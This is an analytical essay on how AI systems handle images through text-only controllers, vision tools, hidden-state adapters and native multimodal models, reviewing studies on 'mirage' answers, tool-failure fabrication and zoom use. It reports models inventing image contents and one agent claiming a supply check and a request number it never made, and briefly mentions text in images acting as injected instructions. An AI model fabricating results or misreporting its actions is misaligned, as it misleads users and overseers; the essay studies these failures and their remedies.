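A tool can attach a confidence value to its output, as the tags in Xu and Sankar's serialized scenes did, but models don't necessarily use such values well. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results with a reliability of 0.10 or 0.95 and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 71.5 percent of the results marked 0.10 and 73.7 percent of those marked 0.95. The labels "Low" and "High" had slightly more effect, with adoption rates of 70.3 and 74.9 percent. A fixed software rule, such as requiring a second reading when confidence is below a set level, would be more dependable than leaving the decision to the controller.

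Confidence in the final answer can also mislead. The controller in the boiler example may rightly be almost certain that 1.6 bar is a normal pressure, but that doesn't mean the reading is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies this problem and describes a trend towards estimating confidence in perception and reasoning separately.

With a sound estimate, the controller can decide when to decline. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, then it should answer only if p − c(1 − p) is positive, which means

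p > c / (1 + c)

If the three-step chain is right 77 percent of the time, answering is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true of a casual question about a photo. For advice about a gas appliance, the controller should ask for a clearer picture or have the user read the dial. But a system that keeps asking for better photos is of little use.

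When the controller can take actions such as paying an invoice, the software can withhold the action until it has evidence. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) proposes a design in which the model can request an action but can't certify the facts behind it. Separate verifiers check the text in a field, the presence of an object or the position of a button, and a gate allows the action only if each required fact is certified with sufficient confidence. Text inside an image can also reach the controller as if it were an instruction, so the design treats image content as untrusted. The verifiers still rely on text readers and detectors, which can misread an invoice.

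## Answers about images that never arrived

Suppose a driver photographs a parking sign, saves it as `sign.jpg` and asks a text-only controller how long parking is allowed. The controller answers that the sign allows two hours, Monday to Saturday, 8 am to 6 pm. Those terms are common, but no vision tool opened the file. When a tool misreads a gauge, someone can at least check its report against the photo. Here there is no report to check, and the driver can't tell that from the answer.

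### How the image goes missing

Sometimes the client never passes the image on. In a forum thread, *Custom API models cannot read local image file paths; pasted images work*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a model connected through a custom API received only an image's file path, not the image itself, and might invent the picture's contents. With Z.ai's vision server, by contrast, pasting an image bypasses the tool.

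The path may also be wrong, or the server may be down. Both normally produce an error message, but a badly written tool can return an empty result marked as a success.

The controller may also never make the call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs in which proprietary models made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote its request and its final answer together, before the tool could run. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run, so the user got the result that the model expected. The software contributed to the problem, since Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with it and in 93.5 percent with a built-in format for calls.

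### MIRAGE

*Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) calls the resulting answers mirages. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes visual input the model never received, without expressing uncertainty or mentioning an assumption. The paper distinguishes mirages, which can be correct, from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to input it did receive. Cactus Compute's small vision model, also called Mirage, is unrelated.

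The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The researchers sent each question without an image or any additional instructions. GPT-5 then judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average.

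The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas number plate read BYR 3342 and that a crowd contained exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90 and 100 percent. Adding a line that listed one attachment also raised them sharply. The companies' chat applications produced fewer mirages than their APIs, but the same line largely removed that difference.

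Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so the results show what happens when software loses a file but still reports it as attached.

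### Assuming an image and guessing without one

On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. Lucky guesses account for part of this. A model that scores 80 percent with images would score about 25 percent by guessing among four options, which is 31 percent of its accuracy with images.

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 of 30 subjects when the missing image wasn't mentioned, and worse in five. They infer that a model that assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. This explanation is tentative, because they tested only one model and the guessing prompt also asked for reasons. Even so, a blind baseline measured with an instruction to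 guess may be too low, which makes the image, or its description, look more useful than it is.

The most extreme result came from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, its score mainly reflects patterns in how people and software wrote them. The model's explanations were also sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that any system examined the X-ray.

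### Filtering the benchmarks

Their filtering method, B-Clean, runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that any of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with images provided. They applied it with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The last column below is a calculation of how much the filter would remove if all three models guessed independently and at random.

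| Benchmark | Questions | Left after filtering | Removed | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 49% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 58% |

With five options, for example, the chance that at least one of three guesses is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, so the filtering doesn't show that three-quarters of these questions can be answered without their images. Filtering can also push scores below chance, as it did with AI2D. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent after filtering, while random guessing would give 20 percent. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering. Filtering changed the ranking of those models on two of the three benchmarks.

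### Does a text-only model do the same?

Apart from the fine-tuned Qwen, these models can take images but were tested without them. The results show a tendency that a text-only controller may share, but they don't measure it in one. A model trained on images has learned to expect them, while a text-only model may have learned to reply that it can't see. *HonestLLM* (2024) includes a test category for that reply, in which a text-only model asked to process an image passes if it admits that it can't or asks for more input. But a controller with vision tools has good reason to accept such requests, so a habit of saying it can't see may protect it less.

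The nearest recent evidence comes from text-only models whose other tools failed. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, disrupted file, database and web tools. Llama 3.1 8B ended 25.9 percent of the disrupted runs with an invented or unsupported answer, and the 70B version 18.7 percent. In some of those runs, the tools returned partial data, which is especially misleading. In a separate comparison across all four models, the rate of such answers was 35.2 percent with partial data, about 20 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with an explicit denial.

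Another test, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed a tool altogether. It gave agents pairs of tasks, one they should complete and one in which a single change meant they should stop. The table shows how often, in percent, each of five text-only models correctly stopped on tasks whose normal version it had completed.

| Model | Needed tool missing | Tool fails during the task |
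|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5 | 31.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76.3 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.2 | 46.4 |

None of these tasks tested vision tools specifically. Failing to stop also doesn't always mean inventing a result, since an agent might instead use an unsuitable tool or stop without explaining why.

In one case, though, an agent invented the whole result. It was supposed to check which disaster supplies were available and then request them, but the researchers had removed the tool for checking. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls, yet it reported 1,200 bottles of water, 450 medical kits and the number of a request it had never submitted. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 also reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. In Liu and colleagues'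 25 cases, only Gemini 3 Flash invented a result without calling a tool, so this failure may be uncommon. But if a vision tool disappears from the list, a controller that behaves this way could invent the parking sign's terms just as easily.

### Filling in the picture from the question

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced mirages to how VLMs are trained. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the answer. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has an average training loss only

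I(A; V | Q)

higher than the best model that uses them. This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose nine in ten parking signs in the training data allow two hours and the rest allow one. Ignoring the photo then costs about 0.47 bits per question, so training gives the model only a weak reason to look.

Ordinary training also contains no questions with missing images, so it never teaches the model how to respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that the question makes likely:

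p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q) dv

where p̂(v | q) is how likely image v is for question q, judging by the training data. For the driver's question, the likeliest image is a two-hour sign, and the model answers as if it had seen one. People tend to photograph and publish what is noteworthy, which would explain why imagined X-rays so often show disease. The averaging is an assumption, not something they prove. Their proof also concerns models trained on images, though a text-only model has presumably read many descriptions of parking signs and could reach the same answer from those.

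In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model may either form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there or answer from the wording alone. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two VLMs to detect responses that barely changed when the image was removed. On radiology questions, classifiers using activations recorded with the image present were right 72 to 75 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for a classifier that read only the response text. Accuracy was generally lower on benchmarks whose wording gives more away, which they take as a sign that both mechanisms are at work there. The evidence is correlational, and they present the division as a hypothesis. For a text-only model, answering from the wording is the more obvious mechanism.

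### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, trains a VLM in two stages. In the first, the part of the VLM that connects vision to language learns to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones. In the second, the VLM is given each question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

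They applied TIDE in 15 training runs covering ten VLMs. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from between 45.0 and 88.2 percent to between 2.9 and 18.1 percent. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs, in percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a blank image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirages with an image from a different field | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirages with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5 | 24.4 |
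| Correct images it wrongly declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The cost varied widely between runs. One run with InternVL3-8B declined 44.3 percent of correct images.

Training with blank and wrong images accounted for most of the drop in mirages. On a separate set of questions, further training with correct images alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. Adding blank images stopped mirages only for blank images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77.3 percent, while the second stage alone lowered it to 6.1 percent.

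In a system with a text-only controller, TIDE would train the describer. That would help if a corrupted file reached the describer as a black picture, but not if the controller never called the describer. A wrong file name often leads to another image of the same kind, which is where TIDE helps least. If the controller sends a photo of a different parking sign, for example, the describer can still answer the question, and nothing in the request would prompt it to decline.

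### Returning explicit errors

Software can make a missing image much easier to notice. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Under their standard prompt, the model never invented a value or a false excuse when the result was marked as an error. When the result was marked "ok", the model invented one or the other in 8.1 percent of cases if the data was empty and 45.3 percent if the value was blacked out. A vision tool that can't open a file should therefore return an error, not an empty description.

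The wording of the error also affects what the model does. The GitHub user andrea-tomassi proposed a change to software that told text-only models that an attached image couldn't be read and that they should inform the user. This message was accurate, but it discouraged models from sending the file to a vision tool. The replacement gives only the image's name and type. It makes a tool call more likely, but it also resembles the attachment line that raised mirage rates in Asadi and colleagues' tests. A safer message would state that the image exists, that the model hasn't seen it, and which path to give the vision tool.

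Sethi and colleagues also required the model to begin each answer by stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Invented values and excuses fell from 14.10 to 0.87 percent of responses. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so we don't know how often this rule would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked.

### Requiring a logged result

A controller's statement that it checked the photo isn't proof that it did, as the invented supply request shows. The software should search its log for a successful vision call on the right file before passing on a claim about the image.

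A program can also compare the answer with what the tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues had a program extract the main values from each answer and flag the answer if none of them appeared in any tool output. Together with other checks in code and supervision by a stronger language model, this cut invented answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was invented, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

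For the parking sign, the program would look for "two hours" in the text reader's output and would have to accept "2 hrs" as a match. It should check every value, because otherwise an answer with one genuine detail could pass despite several invented ones.

### Removing or swapping the image

Before deployment, a developer can run the same questions with the image removed or replaced. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) did this with X-rays, replacing them with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1 percent of its correct answers with either replacement, and LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of them. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, in many cases pointing out that the image showed no chest. With no image, it declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3 percent of its correct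 answers.

With a text-only controller, the developer can swap the file while keeping its name, then read the log. If `sign.jpg` now shows a cat and the describer still reports a parking sign, either the describer is fabricating the description or the software is using an old copy of the file. If the describer reports a cat and the controller still says the driver can park for two hours, the controller isn't using the report. The developer can also disable the vision tool to test what happens when the controller gets no description. It should then tell the driver that it couldn't read the sign.

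## Passing hidden states or pixels instead of text

Suppose a user photographs a fuse box with a row of twelve switches and asks which one has tripped. A describer has to put the position into words, such as "fourth from the left", and a text-only controller depends on those words. A developer can avoid this step by using a small trained adapter to pass the describer's internal vectors into the text-only model, or by giving the photo directly to a natively multimodal model that acts as the controller.

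### Three vectors in place of a sentence

Each layer of a VLM produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the input. The VLM normally uses only the last layer's vectors to choose its words, so its hidden states may hold details that are missing from the text.

In October 2026, three Microsoft researchers presented a way to pass some of these vectors on. Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026), in *Latent-Lens*, connected SmolVLM-256M, a very small VLM with 30 layers, to the text-only Qwen2.5-0.5B:

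1. The VLM processes the image and the question but writes nothing.
2. The software takes the hidden states at the last input position and averages them within three bands of ten layers (early, middle and late). This gives three vectors of 576 numbers.
3. A small network, the projection, turns each one into a vector of 896 numbers, the size Qwen uses for its own tokens.
4. The software puts the three new vectors in front of the question, where they take up three input positions.
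5. Qwen generates an answer. A small trained addition to its attention layers, of a type called LoRA, helps it use the new vectors.

If hₗ is the hidden state from layer l, the vector for band b and its projection are

v_b = (1/10) · Σ hₗ

u_b = W₂ · GELU(W₁v_b + c₁) + c₂

where the sum covers the band's ten layers, GELU is a fixed nonlinear function, and training sets the W and c values. Qwen's input is then u₁, u₂, u₃, followed by the vectors for the question's tokens. Training adjusts 1.3 million parameters in the projection and 0.3 million in the LoRA, together 0.2 percent of the two models' total. The original parameters of both models stay fixed.

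The three vectors from the VLM contain 1,728 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could carry up to 27,648 bits, while a two-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 33 bits. The vectors don't necessarily carry more useful information than the reply, despite their larger capacity.

### A weak version of text

Shahdloo and colleagues tested the system on CLEVR, which uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and on GQA, which uses photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs for the trained setups, with the standard deviation where those runs varied most.

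| Setup | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone, untrained | 58.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen with LoRA, no image | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen with LoRA and text from the VLM | 58.3 ± 5.7 | 61.8 ± 1.0 |
| Latent-Lens | 81.0 ± 7.9 | 65.4 ± 5.4 |

The 22.7-point lead over text on CLEVR is large. The 3.6-point lead on GQA is smaller than the variation between Latent-Lens's own runs.

The text version was also weak. The VLM was prompted to answer in a single word or short phrase, and its replies averaged about one word, so Qwen received a very small model's guess at the answer instead of a description. When the question was how many tiny things were metal cylinders or yellow matte spheres, the VLM replied "Metal", which didn't help Qwen with the number.

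Prompting the VLM for one or two sentences of relevant visual evidence raised the text version's CLEVR score to 69.5 percent, closing about half the gap. On GQA, the score fell to 58.2 percent. Many GQA questions need only a yes, a no or a noun, so the extra text may have distracted Qwen more than it helped.

The text version also relied on a VLM that had not been fine-tuned to write descriptions for this task, whereas the projection learned from 4,000 CLEVR examples how to extract useful information from the VLM's vectors. A simple classifier trained on the late-band vectors answered 70.1 percent of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 58.6 percent for the VLM itself. The vectors evidently contained information that the VLM didn't put into text, and fine-tuning might have taught it to include some of that information.

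A captioning test is even harder to interpret because the text version prompted Qwen to reply with a single word or short phrase, even though the task was to write a caption. Latent-Lens scored 18.9 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, and the text version scored 2.4.

The reported time saving has a similar problem. Latent-Lens took 781 milliseconds per answer, and the text version took 2,137. In the timing test, the VLM wrote a 50-token description, which took 1,523 milliseconds, but in the accuracy test its replies were about two tokens long. Replies that short would remove nearly all of the difference.

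It is also unclear whether using three bands helps. Three copies of the last layer's vector scored 71.5 percent on CLEVR, compared with 81.0 percent for three bands. But in a separate comparison, a single vector averaged over all the layers scored 91.8 percent, and three bands scored 89.6 percent.

### What the adapter gives up

The adapter replaces the describer's readable text with vectors, so if Latent-Lens names the wrong switch, a developer has only a list of numbers to examine. Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that such messages are harder to inspect. A developer could train another program to interpret the vectors, but would then have to check that program too.

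The models are also harder to replace. The researchers made four pairs from two VLMs and two text-only models, and each pair needed its own adapter, with 1.6 to 6.1 million trained parameters. These adapters are small by current standards, but training them requires suitable examples and access to the internals of both models. Hosted models usually return only text, so a developer couldn't connect them this way.

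The vectors pass only from the VLM to the text-only model, which can't request more. Since the VLM processes the question along with the image, a new question about the fuse box would require running the VLM again.

### Giving the controller the image

A natively multimodal model also receives images as vectors and processes them alongside the text vectors. *OneLatent* (2026) describes a pipeline from DeepSeek's text-reading model in which two encoders process the image and a projection converts their combined output to the vector size the language model uses.

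Latent-Lens's vectors enter the language model in the same way, but they are a summary made for one question. A natively multimodal model typically receives vectors for many parts of the image and can use different ones as it reasons. Its language component was also trained on images, so it doesn't depend on a small adapter to interpret them.

Small details can still disappear before the vectors reach the language model. Suppose the fuse-box photo is 4,000 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 1,000. A switch 60 pixels wide shrinks to 15 pixels, slightly less than one 16-pixel patch. A zoom tool can crop the original file so that the switch is almost four patches across.

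Zooming can help considerably. In *Learning to Look Again* (2026), a system trained to choose where to crop raised InternVL2.5-8B's average score on six benchmarks from 52.25 to 64.29. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested stronger models on crowded scenes. GPT-5.4 scored 14.33 percent without tools, 31.22 percent with them and 8.33 percent when every crop came back black. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.33, 56.00 and 12.00 percent. The drop with black crops shows that both models used the content of the crops.

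A zoom might help by supplying new detail or just by making the model process again the vectors it already has. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) tested this by giving a VLM the existing vectors for a region a second time. Repeating the vectors alone accounted for the smallest group of helpful zooms.

### Crops that make no difference

Some models request crops and then pay little attention to them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models that can zoom. They ran each model without the tool, with normal crops, and with crops of the same shape taken from a random part of the image. These are the results on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photos:

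| Model | No tool (%) | Normal crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Calls per question, normal crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 |

DeepEyes averaged one crop per question but did just as well with irrelevant crops or none. Thyme's small drop means little because it rarely used the tool.

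The large drops for the other three models are partly due to runs that never produced an answer. The models often identified a crop as wrong and kept requesting new ones until they reached the limit of 12 calls. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0 percent and Mini-o3 36.6, still lower than with no tool. Both models had the full photo throughout, so misleading crops can lower a model's score even when it could check them against the original.

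Plausible errors again did more damage than obvious ones. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 percent with black images instead of random crops, even without a forced answer. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and went back to the original photo.

The researchers also measured the effect of individual crops. Let g be the probability the model gives the right option minus the probability it gives the most likely wrong one. The visual evidence gain of a crop is

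VEG = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

In the fuse box example, if g is 0.84 after a crop of the tripped switch and 0.20 after a crop of the wall, the gain is 0.64. Requesting a crop can make a model more confident whatever image comes back, and comparing two crops removes that effect. The average gain on V* was 0.053 for DeepEyes, 0.063 for Mini-o3 and 0.198 for Qwen3-VL-8B. g was already above 0.95 before 64 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, so those crops could add almost nothing.

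In 70.7 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs, the model was already nearly certain or none of the crops helped noticeably. In 20.9 percent, it used crops effectively, and these runs contributed 7.6 points to accuracy, more than the overall gain of 6.9. The gain is concentrated in this group partly because calculating g requires the correct answer, so the method counts a run as effective partly when a crop moved the model towards that answer.

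The study covers only cropping by open models, and *VisualNeedle*'s results suggest that stronger models use crops better. Still, the pattern resembles ToolGate's finding that tool output corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

Telling a model in words whether a crop is useful can help. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about half of the correctly answered questions had a crop of the relevant region. The study used a 235B VLM to judge each crop and added its verdict and reasons to the tool's output. With this feedback, the model Thyme improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, while DeepEyes improved on four and got worse on two. The judge was far larger than either model, so its reasons may also have given them visual information.

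### Tool calls that return no picture

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the returned images from training as well as testing. With their method, TextCall, a VLM writes its reasons for a crop and the crop's coordinates, then receives a line of text saying that the software skipped the image. The VLM still has the original photo. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples, one with returned images and one without.

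| Version | Mean of six benchmarks (%) | V* (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with returned images | 69.84 | 78.53 | 4.12 |
| Trained, with TextCall | 71.23 | 78.01 | 2.91 |
| Original model, answering directly | 73.9 | 80.63 | not reported |

TextCall was 29 percent faster and slightly more accurate on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the text of the tool call and that the returned image is largely redundant. But the original model, answering without tools, was more accurate than both trained versions. Tool training hadn't improved accuracy in this experiment, so there was little gain to attribute to the returned images. The comparison also covers only one base model, with a single training run of each version.

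In another test, more relevant to text-only models, they gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 training questions and varied the information provided with them. It answered 51.2 percent correctly from the question alone and 73.5 percent with the image. With the reasoning and crop code from the start of a worked solution, it scored 73.1 percent without the image and 79.4 percent with it. This text excluded the final answer, but it came from a solution to the same question and could describe the image. It therefore worked much like a question-conditioned description, and for these questions it was about as useful as the image.

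### Tools as practice

A model may also benefit from zooming during training and later stop zooming. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3 on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects a person is facing. At the start of training, the model used its zoom tool in about 20 percent of runs. The table shows the results of five kinds of reinforcement learning.

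| Training | Accuracy (%) | Runs using the tool at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 59.2 | 2 |
| The same, with the tool banned | 58.1 | 0 |
| Extra reward for using the tool | 59.9 | 100 |
| Encouragement to vary its outputs | 62.9 | 3 |
| Encouragement to vary, with the tool banned | 57.8 | 0 |

Rewarding the model for zooming made it zoom every time but hardly improved its answers, and it kept cropping much the same areas. Encouraging varied outputs led it to explore more of each image early in training. The model trained this way did best, even though it had almost stopped zooming by the end. Encouraging varied outputs didn't help when the zoom tool was unavailable.

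Kim and colleagues compare tools to scaffolding, which supports learning and can then be removed. A medical test with a wider set of tools gave the same ranking, but the scores were close, at 46.34 percent for ordinary training, 47.23 with the reward for tool use and 48.78 with varied outputs. The evidence is weaker than the main table suggests. Banning the tool lowered the score by only 1.1 points, and the 62.9 is the model's best score on the test benchmark at any point in training. On CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception, the best version scored 78.8 percent, below the 82.9 percent scored by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model from which Mini-o3 derives.

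A text-only controller can't outgrow its tools in this way.

### How well the leading models see

A model can misread an image even when it takes the image directly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models in November 2026 on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent, and miscounted objects 23 percent.

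The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. The benchmark's main score is stricter. It groups the questions into sets of four similar ones and measures how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each. A model that got each answer right 99 percent of the time, independently, would manage all 16 about 85 percent of the time. These are some of the scores, in percent:

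| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 62.4 |

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its vision score only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent, while its mathematics score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent. A controller that uses such a model to describe images is likely to receive the same perception errors.

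The benchmark makes errors look more common than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Most of the pictures were also AI-generated. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how many mistakes a zoom or an object detector would have prevented.

### The three routes side by side

No study compares all three routes with leading models. The Latent-Lens experiments include all three, but only with very small models. The other rows below come from separate studies, and a dash means the study didn't test that route.

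| | Text | Hidden states | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, very small models (%) | 58.3, or 69.5 with evidence | 81.0 | 58.6 |
| GQA, very small models (%) | 61.8, or 58.2 with evidence | 65.4 | 41.8 |
| Delay, same models (milliseconds) | 2,137 with a 50-token description | 781 | 277 |
| Graphics memory, same models (MB) | 2,113 | 2,477 | 1,008 |
| GPT-4o on MMMU (%) | 64.6 through Be My Eyes | – | 68.3 |
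| Campus scenes, 3B models with equal training (%) | 84.0 | – | 84.4 |
| Adding vision to Qwen3-8B | About $250 to train RAPID's describer | – | Over 800 times RAPID's computation, by its authors' estimate |
| Changing the language model | No retraining with RAPID, which ran with four readers | New adapter of 1.6 to 6.1 million parameters | New multimodal training, on 30 trillion tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash |
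| What a developer can inspect | The describer's words | 1,728 numbers | Image vectors, plus any tool calls |

The pixel scores in the first two rows come from a VLM with no training on either task, while the other two routes used trained parts. The comparison shows that the adapter improved on that VLM, but not that hidden states are better than pixels in general. The VLM was by far the fastest and needed the least memory, because it ran without a second model.

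A system with a capable VLM may still use it poorly. *OWLViz* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from around 2025 on 248 practical questions about images, some of which required a web search. The best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27.09 percent with the image, while people scored 69.2 percent. Agents that called vision models as tools did worse than the VLMs, often because they didn't use the tools properly.

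A model that takes images can still benefit from receiving measurements as text. Xu and Sankar gave their VLM the scene serialized as text in place of the photo, and its accuracy rose by 3.8 points at 7B parameters and 9.5 at 3B. When they drew each object's label and distance onto the photo, the VLM scored 12.4 points lower than when it received the same facts as text.
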